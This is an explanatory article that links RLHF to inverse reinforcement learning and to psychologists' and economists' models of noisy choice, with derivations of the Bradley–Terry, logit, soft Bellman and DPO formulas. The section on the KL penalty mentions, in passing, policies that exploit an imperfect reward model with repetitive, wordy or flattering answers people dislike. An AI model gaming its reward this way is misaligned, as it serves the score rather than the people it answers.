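# How reinforcement learning from human feedback relates to inverse reinforcement learning and behavioural science

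## What are RLHF, inverse reinforcement learning and behavioural models of choice?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) and the behavioural study of choice are all ways to infer what people want from what they do. RLHF is a method of training AI systems, best known for its use in chatbots. People compare the system's outputs, and engineers fit a scoring rule to those comparisons, then train the system further to produce outputs that score highly. In IRL, researchers take recorded behaviour, such as a pilot's handling of a helicopter, and look for the goals that would explain it. Psychologists and economists build and test models of how people choose among options, including how their choices can fail to match what they value.

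One person can supply all three fields with data. Suppose a company pays a woman to help train its chatbot, and she is given the request "explain the moon landing to a six-year-old". She may write a good answer herself, which gives the company a demonstration, or pick the better of two answers from the chatbot, which gives it a comparison. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) uses this request to illustrate such a pair. The first answer describes the Apollo program and the collection of samples, and the second describes people who built a special rocket, walked around on the moon and came home safely. Suppose she picks the second answer, but when a psychologist shows her the same pair and asks which answer she would throw away, she chooses the second again. The company now has two contradictory labels, while the psychologist has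 a finding and wants to know why the wording of the question affected her choice.

### Policies, rewards and decision processes

RLHF and IRL take their vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the rewards its actions bring. A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. A reward function scores behaviour with a number, higher meaning better. The usual setting for both is the Markov decision process, which *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines by five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule giving the probability of each next state, a reward function, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A trajectory is the sequence of states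 and actions in one run. Solving the process means finding the policy with the highest expected total of discounted reward.

Arora and Doshi's running example is a driver trying to merge in front of another on a motorway. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, Sun and van der Schaar (2025) explain in detail how writing text fits the same definition.

| Part | A driver meeting a merging car | A language model writing an answer |
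|---|---|---|
| State | Positions and speeds of the cars | The request and the text so far |
| Action | Brake, hold speed or accelerate | The next token (a word or piece of a word) |
| Transition | How the traffic moves, partly by chance | The new token joins the end of the text |
| Trajectory | A recorded stretch of driving | The finished answer, token by token |
| Reward | Unknown | Unknown |

In Sun and van der Schaar's worked example, the state is "The color of the sky". The model picks the token "is", and the state becomes "The color of the sky is". It then picks "blue", which completes the sentence. A language model is therefore a policy over next tokens. Chance enters only through the model's picks, because adding a given token to a given text always produces the same new text, whereas a robot or a driver can't be certain what an action will lead to. The run stops when the model picks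 an end token or reaches a length limit. If the discount factor is 1, a correct answer of 300,000 tokens is worth as much as a correct answer of 300. If it is below 1, the shorter answer is worth more.

This framing is now common. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey of the field, also treats generation as a Markov decision process. Much work on RLHF simplifies it, though. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes the usual simplification, which treats the request as the state and the whole answer as a single action. The complete answer then receives one reward, and nobody has to score each token.

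The difficulty is in the last row of the table. A board game has a rule for who has won, but there is no such rule for what makes a good explanation of the moon landing. A designer who tries to write a rule for good driving has to balance speed, distance and courtesy by trial and error.

### How RLHF works

RLHF began with simulated robots and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) hid each task's true score from the learning program and hired contractors to compare pairs of one- to two-second clips of its behaviour. The contractors marked the better clip, called the two equal, or declined to judge, typically taking three to five seconds. The program learned most of the tasks with between 30 minutes and five hours of human time per task, and the feedback covered less than 1% of its interactions with its environment. About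 an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version of RLHF that became standard for language models. The team used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next token of internet text rather than to do what a user asks. The team hired about 40 contractors and proceeded as follows.

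1. **Supervised fine-tuning (SFT).** The contractors wrote good answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to give those answers high probability. This set held about 13,000 requests.
2. **Comparisons.** For another set of about 33,000 requests, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36.
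3. **Reward model.** The team took a smaller language model, removed its last layer, and trained it to turn a request and an answer into a single number, so that the answer people preferred would get the higher one.
4. **Policy training.** The fine-tuned model answered about 31,000 further requests, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the language model to score better. No person labelled anything at this stage.

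Policy training does not chase the reward alone. With x for the request and y for the answer, it maximises the average of

r(x, y) − α · log[ π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ],

where r is the reward model, π the policy in training and π_SFT the policy as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. On average the logarithm equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and α sets the price of moving away. The KL penalty is there because the reward model is only an estimate, fitted to a limited range of answers. A policy free to go anywhere can find answers that score well and that people dislike, and Liu and colleagues list the usual ones: repetitive, wordy or stylistically overdone text.

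The results made the recipe famous. Contractors preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT to those of the equally large GPT-3 in about 85% of cases, and they preferred even an InstructGPT with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters to the full-sized GPT-3. Two contractors agreed on a pair only about 73% of the time, and the reward models predicted the choices of the contractors whose comparisons they were trained on with about 72% accuracy. Ouyang and colleagues say that the model absorbed the wishes of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than "human values" at large. The contractors were also guessing what someone else had meant by each request.

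Companies seldom run the pipeline only once in production. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers keep revising the comparisons, the reward model and the test requests, so RLHF is closer to a continuing process than to a single algorithm. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) shortens the pipeline by training the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

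### Starting from behaviour

IRL also looks for a reward function, specifically the one that best explains observed behaviour. Arora and Doshi describe this as the inverse of ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward and searches for good behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) supplied the first algorithms and named two uses: engineers could use IRL to give a machine an expert's skill, and scientists could use it to learn what a natural system, such as an animal, is trying to achieve.

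Inferring a reward from behaviour is useful when people can perform a task but can't easily specify the trade-offs they make. Most drivers can merge onto a motorway, but few could write down how many metres of clearance they would give up to arrive a second sooner. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Pieter Abbeel and Ng in 2004, treats the driver as maximising a weighted sum of known features and tries to recover the weights from the driving. In the best-known application, which Arora and Doshi describe, researchers inferred an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features of flight, then used the inferred reward to train a helicopter to perform advanced manoeuvres by itself.

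Imitation learning is simpler than IRL because it copies the expert's behaviour without inferring the goal behind it. Supervised fine-tuning is an example, since this stage of the RLHF pipeline trains the model to reproduce the woman's written answer, not to work out what she was aiming at. IRL infers the goal as a reward function, mainly for a practical reason. A copied policy can fail when the surroundings change even slightly, because it contains only what the expert did in the old ones. A reward function is more likely to carry over, since a program can use it to work out afresh what would score well. However, the expert's behaviour doesn't identify a single reward function. Ng and Russell found that a large set of reward functions fits the same behaviour, including the useless one that gives zero to everything.

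Demonstrations also require someone who can perform the task. Christiano and colleagues turned to comparisons partly for this reason. No human can show a robot with many joints and an inhuman shape how to move, but almost anyone can tell which of two clips looks more like a backflip. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), a survey, notes that learning from preferences and IRL both aim to recover the person's hidden reward function, but the former uses comparisons in place of a human policy.

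### The reward nobody observes

In both RLHF and inverse reinforcement learning, the reward can't be observed directly. The data are things people do, such as writing an answer, moving a steering wheel or clicking on one of two boxes. Inferring what people value from these actions requires an assumption about how their choices depend on their values. This assumption is a behavioural model, and every method of learning rewards contains one, even if its designers never wrote it down as a statement about people.

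We could draw different conclusions from the same data, depending on how the woman who picked the rocket answer makes her choices. If she always picks the answer she values more, one pick shows which she ranks higher, but not by how much. If she sometimes errs, but less often when the gap in value is wider, repeated picks measure that gap. Picking the rocket answer nine times out of ten would mean a wide gap, and six times out of ten a narrow one. If she reads only the opening line of each answer, her picks are evidence about the opening lines.

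Early IRL made the first of these assumptions and took the expert's behaviour to be optimal. RLHF makes the second, nearly always in the form of the logit choice model, which psychologists and statisticians developed decades earlier. In this model, the probability of choosing an option grows with the exponential of its value. The rationality parameter, β, measures how reliably a person picks the higher-valued option. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β rises their choices follow value more closely. Many reward models leave β out, which amounts to assuming it is the same for everyone. Christiano and colleagues modified the model by assuming a 10% chance that the contractor answers at random, because people make some mistakes however obvious the right answer is.

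The third possibility is plausible. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists preferences for length and flattery among the known faults of comparison data, along with "prefix bias", in which the beginning of an answer has an outsized influence on the choice. It adds that the effect of small changes in the labelling screen is not well studied. Instructions also matter. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first when they judged the finished model, which is a deliberate version of the psychologist's change of question. Psychologists and economists build and test behavioural models that separate the effect of a person's values from the effect of the question. Unless somebody builds that difference into the behavioural model, a reward model cannot distinguish the two.

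### Human comparisons in training today

Reward now also comes from two sources besides human comparisons. In AI feedback, a language model rather than a human labeller picks the better answer, often using written principles, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI. With verifiable rewards, a program checks the result, for example whether a sum is right or whether code passes its tests.

The leading companies do not disclose how they divide training between human feedback and other methods. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, reports that training has moved well beyond human feedback alone but that such feedback "continues to play a central role". *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) finds that most providers rely heavily on RLHF and disclose little. Lambert said in a March 2026 lecture that much of the "human" feedback in RLHF now comes from AI, that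 computing power is shifting towards verifiable rewards, and that human preferences "haven't gone away", though work on them advances more slowly and attracts less attention. These accounts can all be true, since human feedback may remain indispensable while other parts of training grow. Lambert's textbook says that the balance between human and AI comparisons in the latest models is unknown, and that no open model has come with fully open human preference data.

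Published training recipes show more clearly where developers have come to rely less on comparisons. The developers of Mellum 2, a language model, chose verifiable rewards over RLHF because a program could check every request in their training set. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) argues that a reward model would only have added noise. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide from November, says that preference training works well for shaping taste but poorly for correctness, and that developers of reasoning models and agents often skip it. Liu and colleagues still regard RLHF and verifiable rewards as complements. A checker works only where there is something definite to check, so it can't assess tone, style or most of what makes an answer helpful, such as whether a six-year-old will follow an account of the moon landing.

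Cost, like convenience, discourages teams from collecting new human comparisons. Lambert puts a small contract for them at around $500,000, and observes that many teams new to RLHF use AI feedback or a ready-made reward model instead. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe from September, has a stage named RLHF that involves no new human judgement. It takes the requests from an older collection of human comparisons, sets the human labels aside, and uses a publicly available reward model for all the scoring. It therefore also adopts whatever that reward model's makers assumed about how people choose.

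## Where does the shared model of noisy choice come from?

The formula used in most reward models is older than the electronic computer. Psychologists, statisticians and economists each arrived at it, sometimes without knowing of earlier work. It then entered machine learning twice, through IRL and through RLHF.

### Measuring without a ruler

In 1927 the Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a way to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting. *A Law of Comparative Judgment* starts from the fact that an observer who compares the same two samples on different occasions does not always pick the same one. Thurstone supposed that the apparent excellence of each sample fluctuates around a most common level, and that the observer picks whichever seems better at that moment. The observer's choice will then vary often when the samples are similar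 in quality and rarely when they are very different. The proportion of times that one sample is picked over the other therefore measures how far apart they are in quality.

Thurstone gave the fluctuations a normal distribution (a bell curve). A year later the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, working on chess, gave each player a positive strength w and set the chance that A beats B at w_A / (w_A + w_B). Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered this rule in 1952, and it is now named after them. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects more than twenty arguments that lead to it, including one from the rules of pub pool and one from the game of conkers. The argument that matters most here keeps Thurstone's model and changes only the distribution of the noise.

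### From noise to probabilities

Let v_A and v_B be the values of two options to a person, and add a random term, ε_A or ε_B, to each. The person picks A when v_A + ε_A is larger than v_B + ε_B. Economists call this a random utility model. Suppose the two random terms are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a bell curve with a long right tail. The chance of a draw below x is exp(−e^(−βx)), and a higher β means a narrower spread. The choice probability follows in four steps.

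1. Write w_A for exp(βv_A) and w_B for exp(βv_B). The chance that A's noisy value falls below x is exp(−w_A e^(−βx)), and B's has the same form.
2. A's noisy value lands at x with density βw_A e^(−βx) exp(−w_A e^(−βx)). In that case A wins if B's noisy value is below x, which has probability exp(−w_B e^(−βx)).
3. The product of the two is βw_A e^(−βx) exp(−(w_A + w_B) e^(−βx)). This equals w_A / (w_A + w_B) times the density of another Gumbel variable, one with weight w_A + w_B.
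4. Any density adds up to 1 over all values of x, so only the fraction remains:

P(A over B) = w_A / (w_A + w_B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(v_A − v_B))).

This is the Bradley–Terry model, with each option's strength equal to the exponential of its scaled value. For a set of any size, the probability of choosing option i is exp(βv_i) divided by the sum of exp(βv_j) over every option j in the set. This general form is the logit choice model, which machine learning researchers also call the softmax.

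Suppose the woman who compared the two moon-landing answers sees the pair many times and picks the rocket answer 75% of the time, so her odds of picking it are 3 to 1. In the model the odds are exp(β(v_A − v_B)), so β times the gap in value must be ln 3, or about 1.10. If β is 1, the gap is also about 1.10. The same calculation works for any other proportion. A gap can also be calculated with Thurstone's normal noise, in units of the spread of one option's fluctuations.

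| Share choosing A | Gap with Gumbel noise (β = 1) | Gap with Thurstone's normal noise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.36 | 1.13 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.95 | 1.15 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.81 | 1.21 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 3.29 | 1.40 |

The two columns are nearly proportional up to about 90%, which is consistent with Hamilton and colleagues' observation that the fitted models usually look very similar. The columns diverge for pairs where one option is almost always chosen, because the estimate then depends on the few times people chose the other. If an option wins every comparison, no finite value fits it.

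Thompson and Singh (1967) gave a psychological reason for assuming Gumbel noise. If a sensation is the average of many small stimuli, its distribution tends to the normal, but if it is the strongest of them, its distribution tends in many common cases to the Gumbel. Convenience is probably a more important reason. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the Gumbel assumption restrictive, but point out that normal noise gives no such simple formula and takes considerable computation to approximate.

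### What the formula leaves open

Only the difference v_A − v_B appears in the formula. If both answers become 100 points more valuable, the woman's picks stay the same, so her picks can't show whether either answer is any good. Thurstone had already accepted this limit. He called the zero point of his scale arbitrary and suggested using one of the samples as the zero and the spread of its fluctuations as the unit. Reward models have the same limit. Liu and colleagues show that when the reward is a weighted sum of features of the text, fitting it amounts to logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' features, so anything the answers have in common cancels out.

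The data also cannot separate β from the scale of value. A value gap of 1.10 with β at 1 predicts that a person will choose the better option 75% of the time, and so does a gap of 0.55 with β at 2, or a gap of 11 with β at 0.1. Someone with strong preferences who chooses erratically can therefore produce the same data as someone with weak preferences who chooses consistently. Setting β to 1 for a single person only fixes the unit of value, but using one β for a pool of contractors assumes that their choices are all equally noisy.

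Economists' theory of revealed preference covers people who choose without error. Krishnamurthy (2025) explains in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* that if a utility function fits such choices, any increasing transformation of it fits them equally well. Choices made without noise therefore can't show how much more a person values one option than another. A reward model infers these distances from people's inconsistency, so they are only as reliable as its assumption about where that inconsistency comes from.

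### Luce's axiom and the two buses

The psychologist Duncan Luce reached the same formula in 1959 without mentioning noise. His choice axiom describes how choice probabilities change when some options are removed. If a person picks tea 50% of the time, coffee 25% and juice 25%, and the juice runs out, the axiom implies that the probabilities of tea and coffee rise in proportion, to two thirds and one third. The odds of tea against coffee stay at 2 to 1. The independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) is this property that the odds between two options do not change when a third is added or removed. Luce's axiom holds exactly when every option has a fixed positive weight and people choose in proportion to the weights, so it is equivalent to the logit model.

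According to *Conditional Logit Models* (2023), a set of University of Chicago lecture notes, the economist Daniel McFadden proved in 1974 that Luce's axiom and one further technical condition together imply that the noise in a random utility model has the distribution used above.

IIA fails when two options are nearly identical. The economist Gérard Debreu raised this objection in 1960 with a choice among three recordings: a Debussy quartet, a Beethoven symphony, and the same symphony under another conductor. Economists now usually teach the point with buses. Suppose commuters split evenly between the car and a red bus, and the bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its paint. Nobody who preferred to drive has a reason to stop, so half should still drive and a quarter should take each bus. But the logit model has to keep the odds of car against red bus at 1 to 1. Since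 the two buses are equally attractive, it predicts a third for each option, which lowers the share of drivers from a half to a third.

The fault lies in the derivation's assumption that the noise terms are independent. Whatever makes a commuter lean towards the red bus on a particular morning, such as rain or a flat tyre, favours the blue bus just as much, so the two noise terms should be correlated. Thurstone's original equation had a term for this correlation. He set it to zero to keep the arithmetic manageable, while noting that a judge in a generous mood may see more merit than usual in both samples.

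IIA constrains a reward model even when the training data contains only pairs, with no third option. For pairs, the assumption means that odds multiply. If people prefer A to B by 3 to 1 and B to C by 2 to 1, they must prefer A to C by 6 to 1, or about 86% of the time. This is a substantive claim about how people choose, and in experiments they do depart from IIA.

### Choices with a future

McFadden turned the formula into a working tool for economics. In his 1972 working paper, *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (published in 1974), the value of an option depends on attributes that an analyst can measure, such as the fare and journey time of a commute. The analyst estimates a weight for each attribute from past choices, and can then predict demand for a train line that hasn't been built yet.

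Many choices also change what a person can choose later. In 1987 John Rust studied the manager of a bus company's workshop, who had to decide each month whether to replace an engine or keep it running. Replacing it costs money now, but keeping it risks a breakdown later. Rust assumed that the manager sees everything relevant, including circumstances that the company doesn't record, and makes the best decision. The analyst sees only the mileage and the decision. Rust therefore represented the unrecorded circumstances as a random term added to each action's reward, drawn from a Gumbel distribution with mean zero. Economists call this approach dynamic discrete choice.

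An ordinary Markov decision process obeys the Bellman equation, in which the value of a state equals the value of the best action available there. Rust's model replaces the maximum with a smoothed one. Write r(s, a) for the reward of action a in state s, γ for the discount factor and s′ for the next state. The soft Bellman equations are

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · (expected value of V(s′)),

V(s) = (1/β) · log Σ_a exp(β Q(s, a)),

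and the probability of action a in state s is exp(β Q(s, a)) divided by the sum of the same expression over all actions. Q is the value of taking an action now and choosing well afterwards, leaving out today's noise. V is the average value of being in a state before the noise arrives. The choice rule is the logit formula again, with Q in the place of v. If γ is zero the future drops out, and McFadden's model remains. As β grows, the smoothed maximum approaches the ordinary one.

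If β is 1 and Q is 2 for keeping the engine and 1 for replacing it, the manager keeps it 73% of the time. An ordinary Bellman equation would give the state a value of 2, but here V is 2.31. The extra 0.31 is what the manager gains from being free to replace the engine in months when the unrecorded circumstances favour doing so.

Rust's algorithm estimates the costs by starting with a guess, solving the soft Bellman equations, calculating how probable the recorded decisions would be under that guess, and repeating the process with a better one. Researchers are still developing new estimators for the model; *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) presents one.

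### How inverse reinforcement learning found the same equations

Ng and Russell's first IRL algorithms, published in 2000, did not model noise in the expert's choices. They searched for a reward under which the expert's behaviour scored higher than every alternative by a clear margin. But real experts make mistakes and care about things that the researcher's list of features omits, so there may be no sensible reward under which the demonstrated behaviour is clearly best.

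In 2008, Brian Ziebart and colleagues dealt with this differently, using the principle of maximum entropy from statistical physics. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. Many policies could produce the same average amount of motorway and number of turns as a taxi driver's trips. Ziebart's method picks the most random of these policies because this requires the fewest assumptions beyond the data. Rawat and Rust report that the method correctly predicted nearly 80% of Pittsburgh taxi drivers' routes in trips held back from training.

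The policy that solves this problem is the logit rule, and its values obey the soft Bellman equations. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) gives an equivalent description, in which the driver maximises reward plus a bonus for the entropy of their own choices. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that this model and Rust's then produce the same values, the same policy and the same distribution of recorded behaviour. For the two to coincide, given the same reward, discount factor and transitions, several things have to hold:

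- The unrecorded part of the reward adds to the recorded part, and is a fresh, independent Gumbel draw for every action at every step. A bad back that troubles the driver all week would break this condition.
- The weight on the entropy bonus equals the scale of the noise, 1/β. Kang sets both to 1.
- The noise has mean zero. With any other mean the values all shift by a constant, but the choices stay the same.
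- The entropy covers only the randomness in the person's choices. Ziebart's 2008 version also counted the randomness of the world, which biased it towards risky actions wherever outcomes were uncertain, and a 2010 version removed the bias. A language model's transitions involve no chance, so for text the two versions agree.

The key to the proof is that a person who picks the best option after seeing the noise tends to pick one with a favourable draw. The average draw for the chosen action equals the entropy of the choice divided by β. Ziebart's model therefore adds, as a bonus for randomness, the same amount that Rust treats as unrecorded benefit.

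Since the equations are the same, IRL also has the problem of the two buses. Suppose a driver has three equally good routes, one along a main road and two that share a first stretch before they fork. The soft Bellman equations give each route a probability of one third, so the driver takes the turning to the fork two thirds of the time. An earlier method, the Bayesian IRL of Ramachandran and Amir (2007), used the logit rule with the ordinary Bellman equation, so it would give the main road a half and the other routes a quarter each. Rawat and Rust count this against the earlier method, because routes with equal reward get unequal probability. But if the two branches only go around different sides of the same traffic island, a half and two quarters is the sensible answer. Which method is right depends on whether the branches are really different options, and the equations don't include that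 information.

Economists and IRL researchers wanted the model for different purposes. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, contrasts an "inference culture" in economics, focused on recovering people's objectives, with a "control culture" in reinforcement learning. Rust and several colleagues, for instance, estimated Danish car owners' preferences to predict how they would respond to lower taxes on new cars, a policy with little precedent in the data. IRL researchers mostly wanted a reward they could use to train a machine.

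RLHF uses Bradley and Terry's model more directly than inverse reinforcement learning does. Christiano and colleagues (2017) valued each video clip at the sum of the predicted rewards of its steps, then put the sums for two clips into the paired-comparison formula. For a chatbot, the value is the reward model's score for the complete answer. The contractor judges behaviour that has already finished, so fitting the reward doesn't require a soft Bellman equation.

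### Is the noise error, or something the analyst cannot see?

The formula is the same whether the random term stands for the person's mistakes or for good reasons that nobody recorded. Suppose again that the woman picks the rocket answer 75% of the time. It may always be the better answer for her purposes, but a quarter of the time she misreads or clicks carelessly. Or she may always pick the better answer for the child she has in mind, and a quarter of the time that child already knows about rockets.

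Economists generally assume, as Rust did of the workshop manager, that people choose well and the analyst lacks information. Machine learning researchers more often treat the noise as error, as in Bayesian IRL and Christiano and colleagues' allowance for random answers. Thurstone would not have fully accepted either description. In *Three Psychophysical Laws* he pointed out that where a quality has no physical measure, there is no objective standard for judging it correctly. The entropy bonus is harder to interpret psychologically, and Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about the randomness of their own choices. They mention a more plausible interpretation by Matějka and McKay (2015), who derive the logit rule for a person who must make an effort to learn about the options and so decides how much attention to give them.

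The difference matters as soon as somebody acts on the inferred values. Suppose β is 1, the rocket answer is worth 1.10 and the other answer is worth 0. If the noise is error, letting the woman choose is worth 0.75 × 1.10, or about 0.82 on average, and she would do better if the company always gave her the rocket answer. If the noise stands for her unrecorded reasons, letting her choose is worth ln 4, or about 1.39, and she would lose 0.29 if the company always gave her the rocket answer. Her recorded picks are identical in the two cases, just as Kang notes that Rust's model and the entropy model are statistically indistinguishable from records of behaviour. Other evidence might help to tell the cases apart, such as whether her picks become more consistent when she has longer to read.

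In RLHF, the unrecorded factor may be who is judging. If a pool of contractors chooses one answer 75% of the time, everyone could be wavering, or three quarters of them could firmly prefer that answer while a quarter firmly prefer the other. Thurstone foresaw this problem when he extended his law from one observer to a group. He thought the extension was safe if the group was "not split in some curious way with prejudices" about particular features of what they were judging.

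## In what sense is RLHF a form of inverse reinforcement learning?

IRL and RLHF both rely on the logit choice model, but that alone does not make them the same problem, since banks also use logistic models to predict who will repay a loan. Two other links are more specific. The demonstrations used in IRL and the comparisons used in RLHF can both be described as picking one option from a set, and only the set differs. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the shortened form of RLHF, also works backwards from a policy to the reward that would make it optimal, which is the central problem of IRL.

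### From two answers to every possible answer

The contractors who labelled data for InstructGPT ranked between four and nine answers at a time. Such rankings are usually modelled with the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of logit choices. The person picks the best of K options, then the best of those that remain, and so on. Suppose a labeller ranks three explanations of the moon landing whose weights (the exponentials of their scaled values) are 6, 2 and 1. The labeller puts the first on top with probability 6/9 and then prefers the second to the third with probability 2/3, so this ranking has probability 6/9 × 2/3 = 4/9.

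Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, use this model to connect the two fields. When K is 2, there is only one choice to make, and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. At the other extreme, the options are all the trajectories that begin in the same state, and the researcher sees only the winner. If R(τ) is the total reward of trajectory τ, the probability of observing τ is

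P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Σ_τ′ exp(R(τ′)),

where the sum runs over every possible trajectory τ′. This is Ziebart's maximum-entropy IRL for a world whose transitions involve no chance, as is the case for text. When the woman writes her own answer, the model therefore treats it as the winner of a contest against everything else she could have written. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible texts of 100 tokens.

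Zhu and colleagues also ask how much data each problem needs. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, and they estimate the weights by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. With n comparisons, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the weights is at most

C · √((d + log(1/δ)) / n),

where C depends on how widely rewards can vary. Four times as much data halves the bound. For maximum-entropy IRL they derive a bound of the same form, multiplied by the number of possible trajectories. Taken literally, a thousand possible trajectories would call for a million times as many observations. But this is only an upper limit on the error, and Zhu and colleagues expect that splitting each demonstration into many pairwise comparisons would improve it. The InstructGPT team did something similar when it split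 its rankings into pairs. Both ways of fitting a ranking approach the true reward as data accumulate, although fitting the whole ranking at once eventually gives the more precise estimate.

The bound measures error only on the kinds of difference that people were asked to judge. A policy that always picks the option with the highest estimated reward may pick one that the data barely cover. For instance, an answer that appears in a single comparison and wins it can get the highest estimate. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four actions in which such a policy falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons it learns from.

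Their remedy is a pessimistic algorithm. It finds the lowest expected reward for each policy that is still plausible given the data, then chooses the policy for which this value is highest. With this algorithm, the shortfall in the four-action case shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The same remedy works in their analysis of maximum-entropy IRL. They also see it as a justification for the KL penalty in InstructGPT, which keeps the policy close to the kind of answer the data cover.

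### Pushes, instructions and the off switch

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) extends the same idea to almost anything a person might do around a robot. The method needs the set of options the person was choosing from, which may be implicit, and a "grounding function", which maps each option to a robot trajectory because the reward function scores only trajectories. The probability that the person chooses an option is then proportional to exp(β × the reward of its trajectory).

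| What the person does | Options | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two trajectories | The two on show | Itself |
| Gives a demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | Itself |
| Pushes the robot's arm as it moves | Every possible push | The robot's planned path, bent smoothly through the new position |
| Switches the robot off | Switching it off, or doing nothing | Staying still from then on, or completing the planned path |
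| Gives an instruction | Every instruction the person might have given | Any trajectory that fits the instruction, all equally likely |

A person who presses the off switch when they could have left the robot alone has in effect preferred a motionless robot to whatever it was about to do, even though they never explicitly compared two trajectories.

Jeon and colleagues illustrate the difference between kinds of data with a robot that crosses a room to reach a goal on the far side of a rug. If a person compares two paths to the goal and picks the one that avoids the rug, the choice rules out every reward function that favours walking on the rug. It provides no information about the goal, since both paths reach it. A demonstration of the same path rules out more, because the rejected alternatives include paths that never reach the goal. A single demonstration can therefore be more informative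 than a single comparison, even though Zhu and colleagues' bound is worse for demonstrations.

That extra information depends on the rejected options having really been available. Jeon and colleagues call implicit option sets risky because nobody observes them, so the researcher may assume the wrong one. If the woman's own answer doesn't mention the lunar module, then under the model this is evidence that she thinks the answer is better without it, though she may never have heard of the lunar module. With a comparison, the company knows the options because it put them on her screen.

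The framework can also combine different kinds of data by multiplying their probabilities, with a separate β for each kind. In the environments that Jeon and colleagues tested, demonstrations were the most useful data to request when little was known about the reward, and comparisons became more useful later, for refining the estimate of it. InstructGPT's developers also collected demonstrations before comparisons, but they used the demonstrations to train the policy rather than a reward model.

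### From reward to policy and back

RLHF normally fits a reward model, then trains a policy on it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) merged the two stages in *Direct Preference Optimization*. As before, policy training maximises the average reward minus a KL penalty of strength α (generally written β in papers on DPO). The derivation has four steps, in which x is the request, y is an answer and π_ref is the reference policy, usually the model after supervised fine-tuning.

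1. **Solve for the best policy.** Let π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/α) / Z(x). The normaliser Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/α) over all possible answers, and it makes the probabilities add up to 1. With this definition, the quantity to maximise becomes α log Z(x) minus α times the KL divergence of π from π*. The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.
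2. **Invert the solution.** Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x, y) = α log[ π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + α log Z(x). The reward is now written in terms of the policy.
3. **Compare two answers.** Z(x) is a sum over every possible text, so nobody can calculate it. But it depends only on the request, so it cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's: r(x, A) − r(x, B) = α log[ π*(A | x) / π_ref(A | x) ] − α log[ π*(B | x) / π_ref(B | x) ].
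4. **Fit the policy to the comparisons.** Put this difference into the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 1, write the language model in place of π*, and adjust the model until the recorded picks are as probable as possible.

The policy in the first step is the logit rule again, with 1/α in place of β and each answer weighted by its probability under the reference policy. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) connect this policy to economists' models of "perturbed utility", in which a person maximises expected reward minus a penalty that depends on the choice probabilities.

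Suppose only two answers are possible, the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and the rocket answer's reward is higher by ln 3, or about 1.10. People then choose the rocket answer 75% of the time. If α is 1, the odds under the best policy are exp(ln 3), or 3 to 1, so the policy gives the rocket answer with probability 0.75. If α is 0.5, the odds are exp(2 ln 3), or 9 to 1, and the probability is 0.9. With the weaker penalty, the policy therefore gives the higher-reward answer more often than people choose it. Inverting either policy gives the same reward gap, because 1 × ln(0.75/0.25) and 0.5 × ln(0.9/0.1) both equal ln 3.

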